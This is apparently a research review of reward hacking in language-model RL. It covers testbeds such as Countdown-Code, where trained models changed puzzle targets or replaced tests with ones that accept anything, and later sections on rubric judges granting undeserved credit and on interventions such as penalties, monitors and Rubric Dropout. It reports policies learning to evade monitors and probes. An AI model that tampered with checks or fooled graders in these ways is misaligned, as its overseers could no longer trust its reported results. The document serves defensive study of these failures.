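*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers, each used exactly once, to reach a target. The policy receives two short files, one with the puzzle and one with the test that checks the solution, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution. The true reward is 1 if the solution reaches the original target with the original numbers. An answer counts as gamed if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

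A policy can game this reward by changing either the puzzle or the test. In one puzzle, the goal was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96, which can be done with 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. A trained 3B model failed to find a solution and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. A trained 7B model replaced the test with one that accepts anything.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with GRPO, two learned to game the reward and the other six got better at the puzzle. The team then added a common preliminary stage, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the test. These included roughly 190 gamed solutions (about 1.2%), because gamed solutions also pass.

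After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never gamed. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had gamed before, began to do so, and they gamed in over 96% of their answers in the final evaluation. When the team repeated the procedure for Qwen2.5-7B without the gamed examples, gaming stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This control shows that the gamed examples caused the change, not fine-tuning in general.

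One percent isn't a general threshold, though. Llama-3.1-8B never gamed, even after the same fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-3B gamed in fewer than 20% of its answers after the full dataset, but in about 80% after a dataset of 2,000 examples of which 5% were gamed. The smaller dataset contained only 100 gamed examples, so their share seems to matter more than their number. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the larger dataset also meant more training.)

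### How exact is an exact count?

In Countdown-Code, only tampering can make a wrong solution pass, whereas in ordinary programming tasks a program with an honest bug can also pass a weak test. Khalifa and colleagues therefore needed a language model as a monitor to tell gaming from bugs when they checked whether gaming had spread to HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the monitor flagged 3% as gaming for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 38% after training on Countdown-Code. The monitor's agreement with people was only moderate to substantial.

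Even tests used as ground truth can be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. In 11 of them, the tests accepted a repair that behaved differently from the reference solution. A testbed that relies on such tests will miss some reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) flags gamed programs by comparing the verdicts of a leaky and a strict evaluator on the same program. The researchers read 400 flagged programs and confirmed that all had gamed the test. With no errors in 400, the share of false alarms is probably below 0.75%, though this doesn't measure how many gamed programs the comparison missed.

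Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid the problem of weak tests by detecting the use of a flaw directly. They took 21 text games, including Wordle and Sudoku, and gave the player access to a small file system containing planted flaws. For each flaw, the designer writes a function

$$h(o,a) \in \{0,1\}$$

which equals 1 when action $a$, taken after observation $o$, exploits the flaw. The flaws are of four types: a leaked solution, a bug in the game's rules, a leaked copy of the opponent's instructions, and a way to alter what the opponent reads.

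Roth and colleagues tested 12 existing models and didn't train any. On average, a model used a flaw at least once in 17.2% of three-game sessions. The rate was 34.8% for bugs in the rules and 3.8% for altering the opponent's text. A model's behaviour with one flaw poorly predicted its behaviour with another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a leaked solution but exploited a bug in 7 of 25 sessions (28%). With so few sessions, a difference of ten percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance.

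The function $h$ records what a model did, but not why. It flags every case in which a model opens a leaked solution, even though the model may only be looking through the files, which the game's instructions don't forbid. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases may reflect curiosity. A testbed for training can avoid the ambiguity by counting only actions that earn undeserved reward, as Countdown-Code does.

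### When the policy doesn't game

A testbed can also fail because the policy never exploits the flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes such a testbed, which the group built from about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploitable flaw. Each type has its own faulty checker, and a secure checker determines whether a solution is correct. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a policy could in principle deduce the flaw.

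EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions, with many variations of the setup. Gaming grew very slowly or not at all unless the prompt explicitly asked the models to look for flaws. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure checkers grew a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the faulty checker missed.

To find out why, EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 of the flaw types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. The two models seemed about equally able to exploit the flaws, but GPT-OSS was much more likely to do so unasked. EleutherAI decided to continue with GPT-OSS.

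Qwen 3 models can learn to game consistently. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a single flaw, and it learned to game in all ten runs. The number of flaws most likely explains the difference from EleutherAI's results. In an early version of the single-flaw environment, the untrained model tried to use the flaw in only 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per step, that is still about one attempt every four steps, and each success reinforces a trick that works on all the other problems. If the same attempts were spread evenly over 26 flaws, a given trick would appear only about once in 110 steps. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 doesn't generalise gaming from one coding problem to another, which fits this explanation.

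Later work supports the choice of a different policy. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of flawed coding environments. Both models reliably learned to game, including in held-out environments with a different structure. But a policy can also be too inclined to game. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) notes that GPT-OSS 20B often games some single-turn tasks before such training, which leaves less learning to observe in an experiment.

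Another remedy is to teach the policy about the flaws first. *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B for EleutherAI's testbed, was trained on about 70,000 general documents about reward hacking and 2,973 describing the testbed's flaws. This training makes gaming easier to produce, but the resulting model can't be used to test whether an ordinary policy would have discovered the flaws.

### Comparing interventions

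Exact labels let an experimenter find out what a perfect detector of gaming would achieve. Wong and colleagues trained on 992 LeetCode problems. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. A flaw in the setup lets a program replace the function that tests it, but the original tests, which the policy can't alter, still show whether the program is correct. A run counts as gamed when gamed answers outnumber correct ones, or when correctness falls below half its starting level.

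The team's first benchmark of interventions, from December 2025, used three seeds per condition and 200 steps per run. With perfect labels, subtracting a penalty from the reward for gamed answers kept gaming at about 0%. Screening, the team's term for leaving those answers out of the update, kept it at 0.9%. Policies trained with either method solved more problems than a policy trained without the flaw. A later version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that the best interventions matched training without the flaw.

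The November 2026 study used ten seeds and 400 steps, and screening with perfect labels failed in four runs. If the true failure rate is 40%, three seeds will all succeed 22% of the time ($0.6^3$). The longer runs may also have contributed to the failures.

Screening failed because the labels covered only successful gaming, so programs that solved the problem and also replaced the test counted as correct. They stayed in the update with full reward, and the policy kept learning to replace tests. Once it did this often, it could also do so in programs that didn't solve the problem.

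A penalty discourages gaming directly, but an imperfect detector sometimes penalises honest answers. Suppose a detector is right with probability $a$, makes its errors at random, and subtracts 3 points from every answer it flags. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the average rewards are

$$\text{gaming: } 0.5 + 3(1-a) \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

Honest attempts earn more if the detector's accuracy $a$ exceeds $1 - s/2$, where $s$ is the success rate. The detector must be more than 90% accurate at the initial success rate of 20%, and more than 82.5% accurate at 35%, roughly the rate when gaming began. Harder problems therefore require a more accurate detector.

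Problem difficulty also affected gaming when there was no detector. On an easier set of problems, 49% of which the policy could solve at the start, only six of ten runs gamed. Extending these runs to 800 steps hardly changed the result, so the easier problems didn't just delay gaming.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this more directly by limiting how many correct programs could contribute to each update of two other small models. The lower the limit, the sooner the policies started gaming, which is good evidence that a shortage of reward from correct programs helps cause it.

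Real detectors did worse than ones with random errors. In most of Wong and colleagues' runs with a simple judge or a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal activations), the policy learned to produce gamed answers that the detector missed. The detector's accuracy before training didn't predict this. Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 both classified about 85% of programs correctly before training, but the policy solved 12.7% of test problems after training with a penalty from Qwen3-235B and 19.4% after training with one from GLM 5.1.

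Wu and Tang also compared interventions. They measured gaming with the flaw present and programming ability without it, so a policy couldn't raise its ability score by gaming. The table shows their results, in percent, for the 4B model Phi-4-mini.

| Training condition | Gaming | LeetCode | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flaw | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 |
| Flaw, no intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 |
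| Suppressing "shortcut" activations while answering | 72.3 | 6.1 | 60.9 |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 61.2 |
| Lower reward for "shortcut" activations | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 |

No intervention fully restored the ability the policy would have gained without the flaw. The best one reduces an answer's reward if the model's activations resemble those it has when processing text about shortcuts. Anyone reproducing it should check the code, because the paper describes taking the activations at the end of the prompt. Those activations would be identical for all answers to the same prompt, so the penalty, which depends on how the activations differ between answers, would be zero.

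Measuring only the rate of gaming can make a harmful intervention look successful. When Khalifa and colleagues added to the prompt a strict warning against tampering, gaming fell below 20%, but the true reward fell to zero. Penalties reduced gaming more slowly but let the true reward recover.

Two other methods changed what the policy learns from. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used Countdown-Code to test an additional reward for resembling demonstrations. A tenth of the demonstrations were gamed, but the policy did little gaming and came close to the accuracy of one trained on the true reward. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) fixed flaws during training as policies exploited them. Over 20 runs, this reduced gaming from 36.9% to 0.06% and raised success on held-out tasks from 21.7% to 46.7%. The equivalent for a rubric would be to rewrite a criterion during the run once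 answers begin to exploit it.

Such comparisons are possible because the runs need little compute. Each run by Wong and colleagues took 8 to 12 H200-hours, so ten seeds took about 100 GPU-hours. A single run of the minimal rubric experiment estimated earlier needs 147 H100-hours.

### What carries over to rubrics?

The researchers make only modest claims about how representative their settings are. Wu and Tang say that production systems don't typically let a policy edit its tests, and that restricting permissions would be simpler than their intervention. Khalifa and colleagues call their puzzle a minimal version of one documented route to gaming and don't claim that it covers natural-language reward models. Wong and colleagues expect gaming in deployed systems to be more diverse and harder to characterise.

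Editing a test is a discrete act that leaves a visible trace, whereas an answer can flatter a judge to any degree and still be excellent. In the coding environment, the programs that defeated screening mixed gaming with real quality. Most gamed answers under a rubric probably mix the two as well, so I expect screening to work worse there, even with perfect labels.

The reward for a successful hack also differs in size. Replacing a test gives a failing program full marks, while fooling a judge on one criterion out of 30 adds about 3% to the score. Rubrics also give partial credit for honest work, but this may not reduce gaming, even though a shortage of honest reward encourages it. When Wong and colleagues rewarded programs in their coding environment for the share of tests they passed, it made almost no difference to how much the policies eventually gamed.

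Two of their other environments are closer to rubrics. In one, a patient's question ends by suggesting a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer, or 0.5 for being wrong but agreeing with the patient. The untrained policy already agreed with some wrong suggestions, and training made it do so more often. Its answers also became more flattering, although the reward depended only on the diagnosis. The best interventions reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 22 to 23 points, to the level of a policy trained without the flaw in the reward, and lowered medical accuracy by at most 1.2 points. This is encouraging for rubrics, though here a judge decided what was correct by comparing each answer with a physician's.

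In the other environment, the policy writes short biographies. The reward adds up scores for detail, correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) and general quality. The planted flaw is that detail gets double weight, a mistake a rubric designer could easily make.

| Policy | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Unweighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
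| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| Trained with double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |

The policy trained with the flaw fills its biographies with invented dates and names, yet it has the highest sum even when all three scores are weighted equally. The sums leave out a small readability penalty, which can only lower them. Wong and colleagues therefore don't use the sum to detect gaming. They count a biography as gamed if its correctness is below 0.20 and its detail is above 0.70. Even when each part of quality is measured accurately, someone still has to decide how much weight to give it.

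The finding most likely to carry over to rubric-based RL is the effect of contaminated fine-tuning data. A team that fine-tunes on answers a rubric judge scored highly will also keep the ones that fooled the judge, as Khalifa and colleagues' filter kept the gamed solutions. An experimenter could test this in CHERRL by fine-tuning one policy on data in which 1% of answers contain self-praise and another on the same data with those answers removed, then training both with the self-praise bonus and comparing how quickly self-praise spreads.

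## Measuring credit that a stronger judge would refuse

Judges used in real rubric-based training have flaws that nobody planted, and most of the answers they grade have no answer key. An experimenter can still have a stronger judge grade the same answers against the same criteria, then count the credit that the training judge gave but the stronger judge refuses. Researchers measure this credit with the exploitation rate, which covers only criteria that the training judge has just begun to credit, and the overclaim fraction, which covers every criterion it credits.

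### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues save a checkpoint every 25 steps and have it answer the same 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but marked it as unmet at the previous one. Their panel of three reference judges grades the same answers. The exploitation rate at checkpoint $t$ is

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_{k,t}\, U_{k,t}}{\sum_k w_k\, N_{k,t}}$$

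where $N_{k,t}$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited and $U_{k,t}$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. The sums run over the criteria of all the test prompts.

Suppose three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, are newly credited. All three reference judges reject the criterion with weight 5, two reject the one with weight 3, and none rejects the one with weight 2. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 0.5. A majority vote would have given 0.8. Requiring unanimity makes the rate conservative relative to the panel, because a single judge can clear a disputed credit. The rate is still too high if all three judges are stricter than a medical expert would be.

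The rate includes only new credits because a lenient judge also overrates the untrained policy, which training didn't cause. Some credits are still new by chance, even if the policy has learned nothing, because it writes a fresh answer at every checkpoint. An experimenter can measure this effect by having one checkpoint answer all the prompts twice and calculating the rate between the two sets of answers.

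With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Within each subject, the two runs differed only in the training judge.

The starting level mostly shows how lenient a judge is, so the rise is the evidence of gaming. Even a rise can mislead, because the rate also goes up when real improvement slows down. Take a judge that always accepts 10% of unmet criteria and 95% of met ones. If the policy's new answers meet 30% of the criteria that previously earned no credit, the rate is

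$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.95} = 20\%$$

If they later meet only 5% of such criteria, the same formula gives 67%, even though the judge is no easier to fool. But in that case, the training judge's score would level off along with real quality. In both GPT-4o-mini runs, that score was still rising at or near the end, long after the panel's score had stopped rising, so the policies really were earning more undeserved credit.

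A policy with a rate of 65% can still have improved overall. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250 and was still 0.360 at step 450. On HealthBench, the policy lost 19% of its gain after the peak, based on the scores that Mahmoud and colleagues list, although they report 25%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B lost only 3%.

The medical result also held for larger policies. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that was undeserved started near 39% for Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and rose by about 25 points for all three, although the larger models earned higher scores from the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repeat any configuration with another seed, so these three runs are the closest they come to a repetition. Three such similar curves are unlikely to be a fluke. The science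 result, a rise of 12 points, is less certain because it has no comparable support.

### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four main runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three kinds of error.

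One criterion from their rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table uses invented answers to show how each kind of error could lead a judge to credit an answer that doesn't meet the criterion.

| Error | Share | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass. (Nothing about dilution.) |
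| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | Haemoglobin levels often fall during pregnancy. (The judge infers the reason.) |
| Accepting a related or vaguer claim | 29.4% | Blood volume changes during pregnancy. |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each error type was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading, not the weaknesses of a particular model.

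The classification can't show what the policies learned, though, because it records which requirement the judge failed to enforce but not what in the answer caused that failure. If confident self-praise made a judge apply the rubric less strictly, the resulting errors would still fall into these three kinds. The proportions could therefore stay stable even if a policy kept finding new ways to get undeserved credit from the judge.

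### Credit for missing content

Editing an answer gives more direct evidence of what a judge responds to. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies "vacuous credit", where the judge credits a criterion although the required information or action is completely absent. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge still gives it credit.

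GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training, deleting everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead and left the required content in place. GPT-4o-mini then kept 93.1% of its credits, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did.

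These percentages probably overstate how little the judges' decisions depend on content. The sample contained only answers that had earned credit, but some may have lacked the required content, which would leave GPT-5.5 nothing to delete. A reproduction should first have a reference judge confirm that the original answer met the criterion.

One vacuous credit can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four answers earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and 0.2 of the first answer's reward comes from vacuous credit. The first answer is above the average of 0.5, so GRPO makes it more likely. Its correct reward is 0.4, which would be below the new average of 0.45, so GRPO would make it less likely.

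Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores per criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. They use the lowest score. Removing the checks on content and evidence from their full method lowered the score by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 2.6 points on a benchmark of dental X-rays. With one seed per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance.

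### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate is expensive. With 300 prompts, 20 checkpoints and three reference judges, a single run requires 18,000 gradings. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. It compares what the policy writes by default with what it writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

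1. Put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. For each answer, calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answer without the rubric, which is how the policy sees prompts during training.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, then take the mean over all the answers.

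In symbols,

$$\Delta_t = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. The size of the gap estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

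This is useful only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good and stay good during training. The panel confirmed that they did in both runs with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, those answers scored 0.75 before training and up to 0.83 later, while the policy never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. In science, the answers written with the rubric in view scored between 0.65 and 0.69.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training, then stalled or widened again. With GPT-OSS-120B, it narrowed until the end. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. For the three policy sizes trained on medicine, this happened at the same step as the panel's highest score at 7B and 14B, and 75 steps before it at 32B. Choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with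 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training reward.

That's a good result for a signal that takes so little compute, but the exact matches are partly luck. The panel gave the 7B policy 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350, so its score has no sharp peak. The correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between the gap and the panel's score are also less impressive than they look, because any two measures that improve early in training will correlate. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Answers grew more with GPT-4o-mini, yet those were the runs where the gap stopped closing.

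The gap doesn't show which criteria the judge wrongly credits or which habit earns the credit. It could also stall because the policy has stopped learning for an unrelated reason. It also misses anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing even though judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

The measure would also be much less useful as an independent check if training targeted it. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) comes close to this by removing the judge and training a policy to match a frozen copy of the base model that can see the rubric. A policy trained this way should have a small gap whether or not its answers are good.

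### The overclaim fraction

Yang and colleagues count all the undeserved credit at a checkpoint, not just the new part. Every 20 steps, their two judges grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar benchmark prompts. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference judge marks as unmet.

Once a policy has learned to fool the judge on a criterion, the overclaim fraction includes the error at every checkpoint where it persists, while the exploitation rate includes it only at the checkpoint where the credit is new. The overclaim fraction is therefore better for measuring how much gaming has accumulated, and the exploitation rate is better for measuring new gaming at each checkpoint.

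The overclaim fraction is also more informative than the gap between the two judges' scores. At step 600 of the 8B medical run, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the reference judge 48.7%, a gap of 39 points. The overclaim fraction was 41.5%, and the reverse error, where only the reference judge accepts a criterion, was 2.5%, so the errors were almost entirely in the policy's favour. An overclaim fraction of 50% and a reverse error of 11% would have produced the same gap, but would suggest a judge that is erratic as well as lenient.

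In that run, the reference score had been falling since about step 240, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. These scores are lower than the acceptance rates above because HealthBench subtracts points for faults. The fall was steeper in science, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found similar growth in undeserved credit with other judges. Before training, a judge from the training judge's family accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half.

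### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed rubric. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, omits a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step. All 16 rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria. At least three criteria always remain. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no compute. Evaluation uses every criterion.

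Dropping criteria at random doesn't change, on average, which answers the update reinforces, but it makes the reward noisier, more for some answers than others. Suppose answer X beats its group through one criterion of weight 10, and answer Y through ten criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 5 points, but X's lead is either 10 or 0, while Y's has a standard deviation of 1.6. A shortcut that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than an answer that is better in many ways.

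The table shows Yang and colleagues' results, in percent, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Criteria dropped | Medicine: reference score | Medicine: overclaim | Science: reference score | Science: overclaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | none | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| 8B | 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| 8B | 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| 4B | none | 23.2 | 47.1 | 41.6 | 46.7 |
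| 4B | 30% | 23.9 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 40.3 |
| 4B | 50% | 26.2 | 41.2 | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| 1.7B | none | 16.3 | 57.6 | 34.4 | 48.3 |
| 1.7B | 30% | 18.0 | 53.2 | 36.8 | 45.4 |
| 1.7B | 50% | 16.3 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 44.1 |

Nearly every entry comes from a single run, so the consistency of the pattern matters more than any one difference. The run without dropout has the lowest reference score in five of the six combinations of policy and subject and ties for lowest in the sixth. If dropout had no effect, each of the three runs would be equally likely to come last, and a pattern this strong would appear about 2% of the time. But the second run of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored only 23.1, and including it raises that probability to 10%.

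The evidence on overclaiming is stronger. The run without dropout has the highest overclaim fraction in all six combinations, which would happen by chance about once in 700 times.

The best share of the rubric to drop is uncertain. On the 8B medical policy, the reference score was 28.7 with 20% dropped, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. The dip at 40% has no obvious explanation other than chance, so these runs can't distinguish between values in the recommended range of 30% to 50%. At 60%, too little of the rubric may remain to represent good quality.

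Many rubrics state one requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout, the refined version, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, in the 4B medical combination, depends on which runs are compared.

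It's less clear why dropout works. Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, no longer earns a reliable reward, though they present this as intuition, not an established mechanism. But the dropped criteria vary by prompt as well as by step. With 64 prompts per step, a generic criterion like "well-organized" that appears in every rubric would still count for about 32 of them, so the template would earn a reward at every step. A direct test of the explanation would drop "well-organized" from all the rubrics at once.

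Dropout should also do little against a shortcut that affects the judge's verdicts on every criterion. If self-praise makes the judge more lenient in general, it raises the score no matter which criteria are dropped. CHERRL's bonus doesn't depend on any criterion, so it would be an easy way to check whether dropout affects such shortcuts.

### Less gaming or slower learning?

Anything that slows training also delays gaming, as the strong KL penalty did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Dropout might also delay gaming by slowing training. Yang and colleagues point out that dropout hardly changed the 8B policies' scores on the full training rubrics, which were 97% to 98% in medicine and 95% to 96% in science. This is weak evidence against a slowdown, because a slower policy can catch up once scores are close to the maximum.

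Their comparison at equal levels of overclaiming is more convincing. When the overclaim fraction in medicine was 40%, the reference score was 28.5 without dropout and 31.3 with half the criteria dropped. In science, at 35%, the scores were 50.8 without dropout and 52.5 with it. If dropout only slowed training, the two runs would have the same reference score at the same overclaim fraction. The advantage also persisted when they extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training data, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse by a few hundred steps.

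Dropout therefore probably reduces gaming, but these differences are no larger than the three-point gap between the two 4B medical runs. More seeds would help, and so would plotting the reference score against the KL divergence from the base model, as Gao and colleagues did. If the curves with and without dropout coincided on that plot, slower movement away from the base model would be the likelier explanation.

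The reduction is modest. In science, the 8B policy trained with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have scored 67.5, about ten points above the dropout run's late average. The early-stopping score is slightly inflated because it is the best of many noisy measurements, but not by ten points. Dropout is most useful when there is no budget for a reference judge to choose the checkpoint.

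Late in training, every science answer from the 8B policy trained without dropout hits the length limit. A cut-off answer can fail a criterion because the relevant part would have come later. Truncation may also explain some of the fall in the reference score and some of dropout's seven-point advantage. To measure this effect, an experimenter could report the share of cut-off answers in each run and regrade a sample generated with a higher limit.

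Even if truncation caused the drop in quality, it can't explain why the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, still rewarded these answers. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of their criteria, while the reference judge accepted 46.0%.

### Reweighting criteria instead of dropping them

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) change the rubric's weights during training for a different reason. They found that 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every rollout in a group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. Such criteria cancel out in GRPO, so the policy learns nothing from them. Their method, POW3R, shifts weight towards criteria on which the rollouts differ.

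For each criterion, POW3R calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts across the group and divides it by the average for criteria in the same category. Calling this ratio $\rho$, the criterion's weight moves towards

$$w \times \text{clip}(0.5 + 0.5\rho,\ 0.67,\ 1.5)$$

Suppose a category has three equally important criteria, which are met by 8, 15 and 16 of the 16 rollouts respectively. Their weights move towards 1.50, 0.98 and 0.67 times their original values. The criterion that half the rollouts meet ends up counting more than twice as much as the one that they all meet.

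Two papers have tested POW3R, and their results conflict. Tyagi and colleagues averaged three runs per condition and tested on 500 difficult HealthBench prompts. Qwen3-8B scored 27.8 before training, 29.9 after training with the usual weighted sum and 31.5 with POW3R. Qwen3-4B and a Gemma model also did best with POW3R. In Yang and colleagues' single medical run, POW3R had the lowest reference score of their 8B medical policies (27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training) and the highest overclaim fraction (42.2%).

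Yang and colleagues tested a slightly different method. Their rubrics have no categories, so they reweighted each rubric as a whole. They also applied the new weights immediately, whereas the original method moves the weights a fifth of the way toward their new values after each pass through the data. Tyagi is an author of both papers, so a simple misunderstanding of the method is unlikely.

The results may be compatible. Tyagi and colleagues used less than a third of Yang and colleagues' learning rate and a strong KL penalty of 0.1, so their policies may have stopped before gaming became serious. In Yang and colleagues' run, POW3R's best checkpoint scored 31.0, close to ordinary training's 31.2, and POW3R fell behind only later. It may speed up learning at first and gaming afterward. When half the rollouts use a shortcut that fools the judge on one criterion, that criterion splits the group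 evenly and gets the largest increase in weight. POW3R gives the same increase to a criterion that half the rollouts meet through genuine skill.

Tyagi and colleagues also used closely related judges, GPT-5.4-nano for training and GPT-5.4-mini for evaluation. If the two share weaknesses, some of the reported gain could be undeserved credit. Regrading the saved answers with a judge from another developer would test this without new training.

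## When correct grading still rewards worse answers

If a rubric leaves out something important, as the bicarbonate rubric did with padding, answers can earn every point fairly and still get worse. The clearest example is the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B, where the exploitation rate stayed low. Their three-judge panel compared the final policy's answers with the base model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the same models preferred the base model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

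The judges without the rubric also marked each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The overall mark fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Each of the three judges preferred the base model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where the overall mark fell by only 0.24. Answers grew 1.7 times longer there, but nearly three times longer on the other prompts. This difference in length is a likelier reason for the weaker reversal than the one Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, which is that HealthBench's rubrics penalise faults more. The policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges giving these marks didn't see them.

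### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might mislead or ramble.

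During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can supply with a stock sentence, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

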